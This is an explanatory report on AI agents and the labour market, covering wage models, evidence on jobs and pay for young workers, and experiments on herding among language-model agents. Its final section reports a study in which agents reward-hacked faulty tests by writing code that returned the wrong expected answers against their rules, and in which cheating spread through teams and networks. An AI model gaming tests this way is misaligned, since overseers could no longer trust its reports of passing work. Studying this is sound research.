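In *We Won't be Missed*, Restrepo (2025) asks what happens in the very long run if AI can do every kind of work and computing power keeps growing. He calls work "bottleneck" if the economy needs ever more of it to keep growing, such as producing energy or delivering goods. Other work, such as hospitality or crafts, is "supplementary" and can stay at the same level while everything else grows.

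Computers eventually take on all the bottleneck work, because a fixed number of people would otherwise limit economic growth. People may still do some of this work alongside computers, and may be the only ones doing some supplementary work. In either case, their wages cannot exceed the cost of the computing that would replace them.

Suppose replacing one hour of an auditor's hardest work takes 50 units of computing, and all prices are in today's dollars. When a unit costs $2, replacement costs $100 an hour, so it doesn't push down the pay of an auditor who earns $40. When the price falls to 80 cents, replacement also costs $40, and any further drop lowers the auditor's wage. At 50 cents, the wage is $25. Better software that needed only 25 units would halve that to $12.50.

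In this model, the price of computing eventually levels off. Once computers can do all the bottleneck work, doubling computing doubles output, so each unit keeps producing the same quantity of goods. If the price settles at 50 cents, the auditor earns $25 from then on, however rich the economy becomes. People can't avoid this limit by doing supplementary work, because firms leave that work to them only while they do it for less than the computing would cost.

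How suddenly wages reach the ceiling depends on what holds automation back. If computing is scarce, wages adjust gradually as computing becomes cheaper. If computing is already cheap but nobody knows how to automate the auditor's hardest task, the auditor might earn $60 until someone works out how, and $25 immediately afterwards.

As computing grows, the labour share of income falls towards zero even if wages do not fall. Suppose it would take 100 units of computing to replace the entire workforce. If the economy has 100 units, workers receive 50 per cent of all income. With 900 units they receive 10 per cent, and with 9,900 units they receive 1 per cent, but their pay is the same in each case.

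Restrepo argues that total wages would be at least as high after AGI as before it, because workers could always set up a zone without AI and produce what they used to. If their output there were worth more than their work in the AI economy, moving them to the zone would raise total output, and in a competitive economy they would already have moved. The argument applies to workers as a group, so those in some occupations can still lose. It is also weaker if workers in the zone must compete with AI for land or energy.

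This result differs from the wage collapse in Korinek and Suh's model mainly because the two models start from different economies. Restrepo's economy has no machines before AGI, while Korinek and Suh's workers start with plenty, and their wage falls to exactly what they could produce without any. Most workers today use equipment that someone else owns, so the wage Restrepo's model guarantees may be much lower than their current pay.

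*Data-Driven Automation* (2026) describes another way wages could stagnate. Work that AI does badly becomes more valuable at first, so people do more of it. But that work produces data from which AI learns to do it too.

### Which part of the job disappears

In the models so far, firms can assign each task separately. Real jobs combine tasks, and a worker must be able to do all the ones that aren't automated. Autor and Thompson (2025) argue in *Expertise* that the effect on pay therefore depends on which tasks automation removes. If it removes the simple ones, the remaining job is harder, so fewer people qualify and pay rises. If it removes the expert ones, more people can do the job and pay falls.

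Accounting clerks and inventory clerks in the United States both lost routine tasks to computers. Accounting clerks lost basic bookkeeping and kept the problem-solving. Inventory clerks lost the more skilled part of their job, such as computing prices, and were left with counting and stocking. Wages in the table are averages adjusted for inflation.

| | Accounting clerks | Inventory clerks |
|---|---|---|
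| Employment in 1980 | 1.62 million | 0.54 million |
| Employment in 2018 | 1.11 million (down 32%) | 1.48 million (up 175%) |
| Hourly pay in 1980 | $13.07 | $14.30 |
| Hourly pay in 2018 | $18.17 (up 39%) | $12.43 (down 13%) |

Comparing two occupations proves little, since much else changed in 38 years. Autor and Thompson compared job descriptions from 1977 and 2018 across 303 occupations, rating each task's expertise by how rare and specialised the words describing it were. Occupations that lost expert tasks tended to have falling relative pay and rising employment. Relative pay tended to rise and employment to fall in occupations that lost simple tasks. Autor and Thompson acknowledge that accounting employment might have shrunk because businesses needed only so much bookkeeping, although weak demand would not by itself explain why pay rose.

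Job numbers can therefore mislead anyone looking for harm from AI agents. An occupation may grow because AI has made its workers easier to replace. The theory also assumes that people still do the rest of the job. If an agent could do both the expert and the simple parts, no part of the job would be left for people, and the ceiling in Restrepo's model would be the better guide to wages.

### Is a lower wage a harm or a transfer?

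When automation went from 30 to 50 per cent in the first example, workers lost 0.46 and the owners of machines gained 0.73. The owners could have repaid the workers in full and still kept all the extra output. In that sense society gained overall, and the fall in wages was a transfer from workers to owners.

Economists call an effect that works only through prices, such as a lower wage, a pecuniary externality. Unlike pollution, which destroys something such as clean water, a lower wage transfers money from the worker to the employer, or to the customer if competition forces the employer to cut prices. If markets are competitive and people can freely borrow, save and insure themselves, such effects are purely distributional, so no change in how much firms automate could make some people better off without making others worse off.

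Korinek and Stiglitz find in *Artificial Intelligence and Its Implications for Income Distribution and Unemployment* that, under plausible conditions, governments could use taxes that do not discourage production to have the winners compensate the losers. Korinek, Jones and colleagues calculate that, in the extreme scenario for 2030, a transfer of about 9 per cent of GDP would restore the lost income of cognitive workers and leave everyone else more than 20 per cent better off. They add that transfers on that scale in response to new technology are unprecedented. In a less favourable version of the substantial scenario, with slow investment and no new tasks, compensation would use up 84 per cent of the gain in GDP.

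A fall in wages becomes inefficient, as well as unequal, when markets don't provide what people need to cope with it, such as credit. *Inefficient Automation* (Beraja and Zorzi, 2022) studies workers who take time to change occupation and can borrow little in the meantime. Suppose automation cuts a clerk's pay by $10,000 this year but, after retraining, raises it by $12,000 three years later. The clerk would come out ahead by borrowing cheaply against the later income, but if that isn't possible, they may have to sell their home and would give up the later gain for a slower change. Firms ignore this hardship when they decide how fast to automate. In the paper's simulations, slowing automation raises welfare by 4 per cent even if the government does not aim to redistribute income, and it still helps when social insurance is generous.

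The lack of insurance causes a similar problem. People choosing a career cannot insure against AI devaluing it, so workers in a few occupations bear a risk that the whole population could share cheaply.

When wages are slow to fall, part of the transfer becomes a real loss. If cognitive wages adjusted at once in the extreme scenario, they would be 42 per cent lower than without AI, but only 2.6 per cent of cognitive workers would be unemployed. If they adjusted very slowly, they would be 3 per cent higher than without AI, but 24 per cent of cognitive workers would be unemployed. GDP would also be about 5 per cent smaller than with flexible wages, and nobody would receive the missing output. Lost consumer demand is likewise a real loss when a slump leaves people and machines idle, whereas a lower price only moves money from sellers to buyers.

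A pure transfer may still seriously harm those who lose from it, particularly if they are poorer than those who gain, and a low labour share might also reduce workers' political influence. But holding back automation to prevent the transfer can greatly reduce output. Korinek and Suh simulate a government that limits automation to make wages grow as fast as possible. Wages then rise indefinitely instead of collapsing. The loss of output is small at first, but eventually the economy produces almost none of what it could have.

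## Have AI agents reduced jobs or pay so far?

There is little evidence so far that AI has reduced total employment. Firms seem to be hiring fewer young people for work that AI can do, although economists disagree about how much of the drop AI caused. The evidence on pay is weaker, and the studies conflict. Most of this research covers generative AI in general, including chatbots that only answer questions. One study from November 2026 measures agents separately, but it compares firms with one another, so it cannot show how agents have affected the economy as a whole.

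### How researchers measure exposure to AI

Few firms report which tasks they have handed to AI, so most studies compare jobs that are more and less exposed to it. Exposure means how much of an occupation's or firm's work AI can do or already does, though researchers' definitions vary.

A widely used measure, published by Eloundou and colleagues in 2024, is the share of an occupation's tasks that a person could do in half the time or less with a language model. Tasks that would also need extra software get half weight. The measure describes what AI could do, whether or not anyone uses it. Anthropic publishes an index based on the work people do with its model, Claude, which is closer to real use but reflects only one company's customers.

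The two measures can rank jobs differently. In *The Impact of AI on the U.S. Labor Market*, Edlich and Slok (2026) calculate a correlation of 0.65 between them, where 1 would be perfect agreement. The average occupation scores 0.33 on the first measure and 0.17 on the second. They also cite a national survey in which existing measures explained only about half of the variation in workers' use of AI.

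A high score also doesn't show whether AI takes over the expert part of a job or the simple part. In Autor and Thompson's theory, that determines what happens to pay.

### Fewer young people in exposed jobs

The best-known study, *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, uses payroll records from ADP, which handles pay for about one in six American workers. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) summarise its August 2026 revision in *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers*. They sort occupations into five groups by exposure to AI and follow employment by age from November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, to June 2026.

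Employment of people aged 22 to 25 fell by about 11 per cent in the two most exposed groups and grew by about 10 per cent in the other three. Employment in the exposed groups is now at 89 per cent of its starting level, which is 19 per cent lower than the 110 per cent it would have reached if it had kept pace with the others. Roughly half of this shortfall is a fall in employment, and the other half is growth that did not happen. The shortfall was 15 per cent in July 2025.

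The gap comes mainly from less hiring rather than more people leaving. Base pay has changed little, experienced workers show no comparable gap, and Brynjolfsson and colleagues find no widespread job losses across the economy.

A shortfall of this size might not show up in national totals. Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *AI Economic Indicators* (2026) track a fixed group of 25,000 firms in the same payroll records. Workers aged 22 to 25 held 7.4 per cent of jobs at these firms in November 2022, and the two most exposed groups of occupations made up 66 per cent of employment. Assuming young workers were spread across occupations like everyone else, a rough calculation puts the shortfall at about 1 per cent of all jobs in the sample. For workers of all ages, employment has grown by 1.1 per cent a year in the most exposed group, compared with 2.0 per cent in the least exposed.

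Brynjolfsson and colleagues do not claim to have shown that AI caused the gap, but they give several reasons to suspect it. The gap remains when they exclude technology firms and computer occupations, and when they allow for remote work and rising interest rates. It also kept widening well after interest rates had peaked. The declines are mostly in occupations where people hand whole tasks to AI, while employment is flat or rising where people mainly use AI to help with their own work.

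Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen also acknowledge that the gap shrinks when they account for education, that some of the divergence began before generative AI was widely used, and that the gap is larger in their sample than in national surveys. Their previous version (2025) estimated a 16 per cent relative decline after removing changes that affected a whole firm, an adjustment meant to separate AI's effect from ordinary cutbacks at particular firms. Estimates of this kind still show a decline in the revised data, but they now depend more on the exact method.

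European studies find a similar pattern among the young but a weaker link to firms' own use of AI. In Denmark, Humlum and Vestergaard matched survey answers with records of hours and pay for 25,000 workers at 7,000 workplaces. Fortune (2025) reported that AI users saved 3 per cent of their time on average. According to the Stanford Digital Economy Lab, Humlum and Vestergaard's 2026 paper finds the same age pattern as in the United States, but the changes at a firm are unrelated to whether it encourages staff to use AI.

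*Generative AI*, an October 2026 article by Bergeaud, Bertheau and colleagues for France's central bank, reports that permanent hiring of young people in France has fallen more in occupations exposed to AI since the end of 2022. Fewer contracts are also ending, and total employment at firms that use AI heavily is about the same as elsewhere.

In the United States, by contrast, Hosseini Maasoum and Lichtinger found that junior employment drops sharply at firms that adopt AI compared with firms that don't. The Danish result could mean that something other than AI is holding back young workers, or that AI affects hiring even at firms that don't promote its use, for example because they expect to need fewer juniors soon. Comparing firms' current policies cannot distinguish between these explanations.

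### The study of agents themselves

*The Rise of Agents and the Labor Market* (Borri, Cheremukhin and colleagues, 2026) measures how fast the use of AI agents is growing and infers from share prices which firms are exposed to that growth.

Borri and colleagues take their usage data from OpenRouter, a service that passes users' requests to more than 400 AI models. Models process text in small pieces called tokens, and OpenRouter's records cover about two quadrillion of them, or 2 per cent of global use. The researchers count tokens as agentic if the model ends its response by calling an outside tool, for example to run code or search a database. The agentic share of tokens rose from 8.5 per cent in September 2025 to 76.8 per cent a year later.

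For each listed company, the study takes 26 weeks of share returns, removes the effect of market-wide movements, and calculates whether the shares did better or worse in weeks when agentic use grew quickly. The result is the company's "agentic beta". Suppose that in those weeks a retailer's shares tend to gain 1 per cent more than the market's movement would predict, while a hospital chain's tend to lose half a per cent. The retailer has a higher beta, so the study treats it as more exposed.

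Finally, Borri and colleagues test whether firms with higher betas later advertise fewer jobs. Their sample covers 1,784 listed companies and 34.8 million job postings, about 18 per cent of the postings in the database. They compare firms in the same industry and allow for differences in size, finances and recent performance. A beta one standard deviation higher (roughly the gap between an average firm and one that ranks above 84 per cent of firms) predicts 2.11 per cent lower growth in postings over the next six months and 3.20 per cent over nine. Exposure to AI use in general has no significant effect once agentic exposure is included.

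Share prices and job postings might both respond to something else, such as news about a firm's prospects. Borri and colleagues therefore study the release of Claude Code 2.0, an improved version of Anthropic's coding agent, on 29 September 2025. They hold each firm's beta at its value just before the release and follow its job postings afterwards. Between January 2024 and the release, postings at firms with high and low betas did not differ significantly in any month. Over the six months after the release, postings grew 4.73 per cent less for each standard deviation of exposure.

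The next table breaks down that six-month result after also allowing for general AI exposure, which reduces the overall figure to 4.2 per cent.

| Type of job advertised | Difference in growth per standard deviation |
|---|---|
| All jobs | −4.2% |
| Senior titles | −0.4% (not significant) |
| All other titles | −4.5% |
| Six or more years' experience required | +1.5% (not significant) |
| Up to five years' experience required | −4.9% |
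| Use of AI tools expected | −0.2% (not significant) |
| No mention of using AI tools | −5.2% |

The overall effect is about 82 fewer postings over six months for a firm with the average number, 2,006. Postings with junior titles fell by 5.0 per cent and all others by 3.7 per cent, but that difference is too small to be statistically reliable.

The study counts a firm as more exposed to agents if it has a high beta, meaning that its shares do well when agent use grows. A firm that agents are hurting, perhaps because its customers now use them for work they used to pay it to do, has a low or negative beta and counts as less exposed. If that firm also stops hiring, the measured gap between more and less exposed firms shrinks. The study is therefore better at detecting firms that profit from agents while hiring less than at detecting the harm agents do to other firms.

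Share prices are also a noisy guide. The betas rest on only 26 weekly returns, investors may be wrong about who will use agents, and OpenRouter's customers may not be typical of AI users. Such random error would usually make a real effect look smaller. More worryingly, the betas may partly reflect something else that rises and falls with AI use, such as investors' mood. Borri and colleagues check the betas against company filings, and the connection is real but weak. A one-standard-deviation increase in beta raises the chance that a firm mentions AI agents in its filings over the next six months by 1.4 percentage points, from an average of 5.5 per cent. After the Claude Code release, the beta alone explains less than 1 per cent of the variation in the growth of firms' job postings.

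The results by industry are also hard to explain. The effect is largest in health, at 6.7 per cent after the release, but small and not statistically significant in high technology and telecoms, where a better coding agent should matter most.

Finally, job postings can fall while employment stays the same, because firms advertise less when fewer employees leave. The sample also leaves out unlisted companies, which might hire workers that listed firms no longer want.

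### Has pay fallen?

Edlich and Slok, of the investment firm Apollo, find a fall in pay but not in employment. They use official figures for 321 occupations from 2015 to 2025 and call an occupation highly exposed if it scores at least 0.5 on Anthropic's index. Only 11 occupations qualify, including programmers, customer service representatives and data entry clerks. Together, the 11 employ 5.8 million people.

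From 2023 to 2025, real pay in these occupations was on average 6.7 per cent lower than if it had moved in line with pay in the others. This is not a yearly rate, although Edlich and Slok describe it as slower wage growth. They suggest that firms are benefiting from AI by holding down pay instead of cutting staff.

The result depends heavily on the exposure cut-off. Lowering it to 0.4 reduces the shortfall to 1.9 per cent. Raising it to 0.6, which should pick out the jobs where AI does most, reduces the shortfall to 1.7 per cent, which is no longer statistically significant. The paper describes these results as support for its finding, but an effect of AI ought to grow with exposure, and this one is largest at the middle cut-off.

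Their figures for individual occupations are also mixed. Real pay fell by 6.1 per cent for programmers but rose by 2 to 3 per cent for customer service representatives, data entry clerks, medical records specialists and market research analysts. Across all 321 occupations, it rose by an average of 0.4 per cent between 2022 and 2024. The main estimate compares recent pay with the 2015 to 2022 average, so part of the shortfall may have arisen before AI was in wide use.

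The finding of no employment effect is also uncertain. The central estimate is a fall of about 6 per cent, with a margin of error from a fall of about 21 per cent to a rise of about 11 per cent. With so few exposed occupations, the method could miss a large loss of jobs.

*AI暂时还没抢走你的工作，但已经在冲击你的钱包* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网, relays objections that other economists raised in CNBC's coverage. Ben Zipperer of the Economic Policy Institute, a think tank, thinks AI may well put pressure on pay but considers the sample too small for a convincing conclusion. Zipperer adds that if AI makes software cheaper, firms can spend the savings elsewhere and raise demand for other workers. Pay in exposed jobs would then fall behind partly because other people's pay had risen.

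Daron Acemoglu of MIT sees no convincing evidence yet that AI has significantly affected pay in any industry or group, because many occupations still make little use of specialised AI tools. But he does see growing evidence that it is affecting entry-level jobs. In the long run, he expects AI to affect American workers more by lowering their pay than by reducing the number of jobs, because they change jobs easily and have a weak safety net.

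The two job studies do not show falling pay either, though neither rules it out. Brynjolfsson and colleagues find little change in base pay, which excludes bonuses and shares. Borri and colleagues find that the average advertised salary rose slightly at exposed firms after the Claude Code release, but the rise is mostly not statistically significant after controlling for industry and firm characteristics. Those firms also advertised fewer non-senior jobs, which would raise the average even if pay for each kind of job stayed the same. An analysis by the Federal Reserve Bank of Dallas found no direct link between AI exposure and overall pay, but some signs of pressure on pay in occupations that require little experience.

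### Why graduate unemployment has not jumped

If firms are hiring fewer young people, this should show up in unemployment among new graduates. *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates* (Fairlie and Wu, 2026) looks for it in the household survey that the US government uses to measure unemployment. The paper covers people aged 22 to 25 with a bachelor's degree in June, July and August 2026. Graduates enter the job market in those months, and their unemployment rate is normally almost two percentage points higher than in the rest of the year.

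Young graduates' unemployment rate did not jump in the summer of 2026 compared with the four previous summers, and it did not rise significantly relative to the rates for older graduates or young people without degrees. When Fairlie and Wu also counted graduates who wanted a job but were not actively looking, the rate was nearly two percentage points higher but still showed no significant increase in 2026.

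This result is consistent with the payroll findings. Suppose 40 out of 100 graduates would normally start in exposed occupations, but firms now hire only 32. If the other eight find work in shops or care homes, employment of young graduates in exposed jobs drops by 20 per cent but unemployment doesn't change. The eight may still earn less and miss the training that leads to senior jobs.

Surveys can also miss moderate changes. If a survey reached 1,000 such graduates and found 8 per cent unemployed, the margin of error would be about 1.7 percentage points either way, so a true rise of one point could easily go unnoticed. According to a review from the think tank Brookings, the household survey is much smaller than ADP's records, which makes it hard to study narrow age groups by level of exposure. But ADP's records may not represent the country.

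### AI or the end of the pandemic boom?

AI's effect is hard to isolate because other changes happened around the same time. Interest rates rose steeply in 2022, the year ChatGPT came out, and technology firms were starting to reverse their rapid pandemic hiring. Programmers are highly exposed to AI, but they would have been vulnerable to both changes even without it.

According to the Brookings review, Iscenko and Millet find that job postings fell more in occupations exposed to AI, but that the decline began in 2022, before ChatGPT's release. They think rising interest rates fit that timing better than AI does. Remote work is another possible explanation. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab reports that Lambert and Schindler find a smaller share of junior hires in exposed jobs, but can explain it by how much of the work can be done remotely. Fairlie and Wu also find some evidence that graduate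 unemployment in 2026 was higher in occupations suited to remote work.

These explanations fit 2022 and 2023 better than the period since. Interest rates cannot easily explain why a gap among young workers was still widening in mid-2026, or why firms with high agentic betas followed the same path as other firms until September 2025 and only then began to advertise fewer jobs.

The same difficulty affects a widely reported estimate that the United States is short of 1.5 million white-collar jobs. *1m+ missing jobs* (Irwin and Brown, 2026) describes the November report behind the estimate, by RAISE US and the Burning Glass Institute, which studies the labour market. The report extends the 2005 to 2019 growth trend to the present, which gives about 33.4 million white-collar jobs, and compares that with the actual number of about 31.9 million. White-collar employment has fallen by about 700,000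 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy has added 4.4 million jobs.

The researchers believe that firms never hired the missing workers, and they caution that interest rates and the end of pandemic over-hiring may account for part of the gap. The estimate also depends on the assumption that the old trend would have continued. If causes other than AI would have made white-collar employment grow about two-thirds of a percentage point a year more slowly after 2019, no jobs would be missing. The report's figures on job postings are more closely tied to AI. In industries that use AI widely, the entry-level share of postings was 3 to 8 per cent below its recent average in the year to June 2026, while the share in the wider economy hardly changed.

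### Is there a collective effect?

Most of these studies compare exposed workers or firms with less exposed ones, so they can miss harm that affects both groups. Suppose agents lead exposed firms to cut hiring by 5 per cent, and the resulting loss of consumer spending reduces hiring at every firm by a further 3 per cent. Hiring then falls by 8 per cent at exposed firms and by 3 per cent elsewhere. A study that compares the two groups would find only the 5 per cent difference and miss the 3 per cent collective effect.

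The comparison can also overstate the fall in total hiring. Suppose the two groups of firms are the same size, and everyone the exposed firms turn away finds a job at the others. Hiring falls by 5 per cent in one group and rises by 5 per cent in the other. The study reports a gap of 10 percentage points, although total hiring has not changed.

The 19 per cent gap among young workers, the fall in postings at firms exposed to agents and the shortfall in pay are all relative figures. They are evidence about particular occupations and firms, and cannot be turned directly into national losses. Edlich and Slok multiply their pay estimate by the number of exposed workers and put the lost income at $28 billion a year, which would be right only if AI had left everyone else's pay unchanged.

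In the agents study, much of the gap in job advertising between firms comes from growth at the less exposed ones. Nine months after the Claude Code release, the quarter of firms with the lowest betas were advertising about 7 per cent more jobs than before, while the quarter with the highest were advertising about 1 per cent fewer. There is no sign of a general slump in hiring in these figures, but they don't measure how many jobs firms would have advertised without agents.

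National totals can capture a collective effect, but they combine it with everything else in the economy. In October 2026, the Budget Lab at Yale University found no connection between its measures of AI use and employment or unemployment, according to EconoTimes' *Economists Test AI as Effects on Research Jobs Remain Unclear* (2026). Changes in the mix of occupations had not clearly followed the arrival of AI either. This is evidence against a large effect on jobs, but a loss of around 1 per cent could go undetected.

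There is also little sign of the mass layoffs that the demand trap requires. In an August survey by the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, cited in Apollo (2026), 4 per cent of the service firms using AI and none of the manufacturers reported laying people off because of it. Many more were retraining staff. Reduced hiring could still weaken demand, since people who never get a job also spend less, though more slowly than layoffs would.

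Demand also depends on whether firms invest the wages they save. Borri and colleagues find that capital spending grew about 9 per cent faster for each standard deviation of exposure to AI use in general. Exposure to agents made no significant difference, so there is no sign yet that the firms cutting back on job postings are spending the savings on new equipment.

The labour share is the figure that looks most like a collective effect on workers. In the second quarter of 2026, workers received 52.8 per cent of the output of American businesses outside farming, according to 凤凰网, the lowest share since the series began in 1947. Real wages and salaries also fell by 0.4 per cent in the year to June. But the labour share has been falling for decades, and pay growth has been slowing from the unusually high rates of the pandemic years. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab finds no break in productivity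 growth, though a large wave of automation should eventually cause one. If AI is lowering the labour share without raising productivity much, that combination would be bad for wages.

All of these data cover only the beginning of agents' wide use. OpenRouter handled 1.8 trillion agentic tokens in September 2025, 120 trillion in June 2026 and more than 370 trillion in September 2026. Part of that increase comes from OpenRouter's own growth. Even so, the payroll records end in June and the pay figures in 2025, so both miss the months when agent use was highest.

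## Why might separate AI agents all make the same choice, and do they?

Separate AI agents may make the same choice because they copy one another, because they share a model or data, or because each gains by acting before the others or along with them. All three reasons applied in the hypothetical bank failure. The first 600 savings assistants judged the same report alike, and the other 400 followed them to withdraw savings before the cash ran out.

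From outside, the causes look alike. They differ in what would stop them.

| Cause | If agents could not see one another's choices | If every agent ran on a different model |
|---|---|---|
| Copying | It would stop | It could continue |
| Shared model or data | It would continue | It would weaken, if the models really err differently |
| Gain from acting first or together | It could continue, because agents can guess what others will do | It could continue |

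Discussions of AI in finance often call all of this herding. In this section the word means only copying.

### How copying misleads careful choosers

Copying others can be sensible for each individual and still lead the whole group to the wrong answer. The economist Abhijit Banerjee showed this in *A Simple Model of Herd Behavior* (1992). The same year, Sushil Bikhchandani, David Hirshleifer and Ivo Welch published a similar theory of information cascades, in which each individual sets aside private evidence and follows those who chose earlier.

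Suppose several purchasing agents choose in turn between two suppliers, A and B, which are equally likely to be the better one. Each agent has privately run one test, which picks the better supplier 70 per cent of the time. Each sees the earlier agents' choices but not their test results. If those choices and its own test together favour neither supplier, an agent follows its own test.

The first agent follows its test, and the second does too, because a contrary test would leave the evidence evenly balanced. Later agents can therefore infer both results from their choices. Suppose both chose A and the third agent's test favours B. It has two results for A and one for B, so A is still 70 per cent likely to be better, and the agent rationally chooses A. But it would have chosen A whatever its test result, so the fourth agent learns nothing from its choice. The fourth agent and all later ones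 are therefore in the same position as the third.

The first two tests are both right 49 per cent of the time and both wrong 9 per cent of the time. When they disagree, the next two agents start over. The crowd therefore ends up wrong with probability 0.09/(0.49 + 0.09), or about 15.5 per cent, however long the line is. If the agents had pooled their tests and followed the majority, a group of 11 would have been wrong 7.8 per cent of the time, and a group of 101 less than once in 50,000.

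Each follower benefits, because the crowd is right 84.5 per cent of the time and a single test is right only 70 per cent of the time. Later agents are worse off, because they never learn what the follower's test showed. This is an externality like the others in this subject, but the harm is a loss of evidence.

A cascade is also fragile. A thousand agents may have chosen A based on only two test results, so a newcomer whose test indicates B and is right 90 per cent of the time should choose B. If the others know how accurate that test is, they may switch too.

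### A trading test in which models rarely copied

In a market, prices can prevent a cascade because joining the crowd becomes more expensive. Suppose an asset is equally likely to be worth 0 or 100, and each trader has a private signal that is right 70 per cent of the time. After two purchases, a price that fully reflects them is about 84.5. The next trader should still follow their own signal, because they would value the asset at 70 if the signal is bad and at about 93 if it is good, so they should sell in the first case and buy in the second.

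Marco Cipriani and Antonio Guarino tested this on 32 finance professionals in London in a study published in 2009. Hansen and Lee (2025), in *Financial Stability Implications of Generative AI*, repeated the experiment with four language models from Anthropic, Meta and Amazon. In one version, the price adjusts fully, as above, and traders always do best by following their own signals. In the other, the dealer who sets the price doubts that the traders know anything, so the price moves slowly. Under the economic model's formulas, the price reaches only about 58 after two purchases, when even a trader with a bad signal should value the asset at about 69, so it is profitable to copy the earlier buyers.

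In the 2026 revision by Hansen and Lee, the models followed their own signals in 61 to 97 per cent of decisions, compared with 46 to 51 per cent for the professionals.

| Share of decisions | Professionals | Language models |
|---|---|---|
| Followed own signal, price adjusts fully | 46% | 61% |
| Followed own signal, price adjusts slowly | 51% | 97% |
| Same trade whatever the signal, price adjusts fully | 19% | 9% |
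| Same trade whatever the signal, price adjusts slowly | 12% | 0% |
| Copied the majority, price adjusts fully | about 5% | 0% |
| Copied the majority, price adjusts slowly | about 6% | 0% |

The professionals did not copy much either. When the models ignored their signals, they always traded against the crowd. The models also differed more than the averages show. With full price adjustment, Llama 3 followed its signal 98 per cent of the time and Claude 3.5 Sonnet only 37 per cent, though Claude often declined to trade rather than trade against its signal.

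The models' explanations suggest that they didn't take earlier trades into account, rather than considering them and deciding not to copy. They typically valued the asset at 70 after a good signal and 30 after a bad one, whatever earlier traders had done. When prices adjusted slowly, copying was the most profitable choice in 37 per cent of their decisions, but the models never copied. When Hansen and Lee told the models whenever copying would be profitable, they copied in 47 per cent of decisions, and their expected profit per trade roughly quadrupled.

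A trading firm would presumably want its agents to learn from past trades if that made money. The low rate of copying may therefore be a weakness of untuned models from 2024 and early 2025 that firms will correct. Nagaraj and Lee (2026), in *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability*, consider the evidence mixed. Off-the-shelf models seem reluctant to follow others, but operators can change that through their instructions.

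### A music test in which they copied a lot

Language models copied far more in an experiment with no prices and no stated odds. *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades* (Hashemi, Ji and colleagues, 2026) adapted a 2006 study called Music Lab. In that study, people chose among unfamiliar songs, and some of them could see how often others had downloaded each one.

Each agent saw the titles of 48 newly generated songs, picked four, read their lyrics and decided which to recommend. For each of 13 models, one group of 1,440 agents chose without knowing what others had done. Another 16 groups of 720 agents saw a running count of recommendations, and half of these groups also saw the most popular songs listed first.

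Random halves of a group produced nearly the same chart when agents couldn't see the counts, but different songs won in different groups when they could. For all 13 models, when the list ranked songs by popularity, the first 30 agents' choices predicted a song's later success better than its appeal to the uninfluenced group did. The study also measured how far choices strayed from independent judgement. The models' average was about four times that of the people in Music Lab with ranked lists and nine times with unranked ones.

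In 15 of 16 human groups, later choices matched the songs' independent appeal better than earlier ones had, but the models showed no such consistent improvement.

More capable models diverged less. With ranked lists, the correlation between a model's general ability score and its divergence was −0.85, and GPT-5 came close to the human level. If that trend continues, the newest models may copy less in simple tasks like this one. But Hashemi and colleagues found that models that copied less did not reliably recover from a bad start, and they expect harder tasks or pressure from other agents could increase copying again.

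The comparison with people is rough because the people listened to music and could choose how many songs to try, while the agents read lyrics and had to pick exactly four. All the agents in a group also ran on the same model, so they would share any bias toward popular songs.

The trading and music results are compatible because the conditions differed. Traders had a clear signal of known accuracy, and those who followed others late got a worse price. The music agents had 48 titles and little other information, so popularity was an obvious cue, and there was no penalty for following it. Agents that shop, search or write reviews will often be in a similar position to the music agents.

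Developers may be able to predict some dangerous collective behaviour by testing single agents, without simulating a whole population, provided the tests include the behaviour of others. *Predictability of Collective Behavior in Networks of LLM Agents* (2026) studies agents that decide whether to share a post after seeing how many of their contacts have shared it. Measuring how a single agent's decision changes with that number was enough to predict whether a post would spread through a network and how many initial sharers it needed. Measurements that ignored the number failed to predict this.

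### How cheating spreads between agents

Agents can also pick up behavior from one another, including behavior their instructions forbid. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments with about 20,000 agents on programming problems. Reward hacking means earning a passing score by exploiting a flaw in the grading instead of doing the task. Each problem contained a faulty test that no correct program could pass. Agents could submit correct code and fail, report the fault, or cheat by writing code that produced the wrong answer the test expected, which the rules prohibited.

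In the team experiments, agents could open a record of their teammates' submissions. An automatic check labelled code "accepted" if it passed the visible tests. The results below are for one OpenAI model, gpt-5.6-luna, which Vaid used in most of the experiments.

| What the agent saw | Share that cheated |
|---|---|
| No teammates | 7% |
| Only honest work by teammates | 4% |
| A teammate's accepted cheat | 94% |
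| An accepted cheat, with a note that an audit had reversed the acceptance | 68% |
| A cheat that an AI reviewer had almost always rejected | 34% |
| An accepted cheat, with a teammate's warning | 82% |
| An unlabelled cheat, with the same warning | 20% |

The 94 per cent comes from live teams, where a problem that is easy to cheat on could have led to both the first cheat and the later ones. Vaid's experiments with planted records show that the ease of the problem is not the main explanation. Adding one accepted cheat to the record raised cheating from 44 to 96 per cent for the same model, from 9 to 86 per cent for gpt-4.1 and from 17 to 58 per cent for gpt-5.6-terra.

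The 44 per cent starting level is high because these agents had read a sentence saying that code passing the visible tests would count as accepted. This sentence was enough to start the cheating even without other agents to imitate. Of 68 lone agents who read it, 30 cheated, compared with 4 of 68 team agents who had an empty record and had not read it. In live teams that began with an empty record and the same sentence, a third of agents cheated in the first round.

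This influence differs from an information cascade, which changes what agents believe and should collapse once they learn that the earlier choice was wrong. Vaid's agents already had the rule in their instructions, and many still copied a cheat that the record marked as rejected. They seem to have taken the record as both permission to cheat and an example of how to do it. Permission explains why the "accepted" label mattered so much, and why agents often cited it in their written reasoning. The example mattered because every honest solution failed, so a teammate's cheat was the only working solution they could see. The agents wrote their own version of the trick rather than pasting in the teammate's code.

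Vaid also planted one persistent cheater in each of several networks of 256 agents, where each agent saw the unlabelled work of six neighbours. The share that cheated rose from 11 per cent in the next round to 30 per cent three rounds later. Of the agents with a cheating neighbour, 44 per cent cheated, compared with 2 per cent of the rest. When honest agents posted warnings, 12 per cent of agents cheated after the same three rounds.

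The habit of cheating weakened outside the setting that produced it. Within a single conversation, 70 per cent of agents that had seen an accepted cheat went on to cheat on a new problem, compared with 32 per cent of those that had not. When a new agent took over with only the first one's notes, the figures were 39 and 32 per cent. In the large networks, no agent cheated on the second problem.

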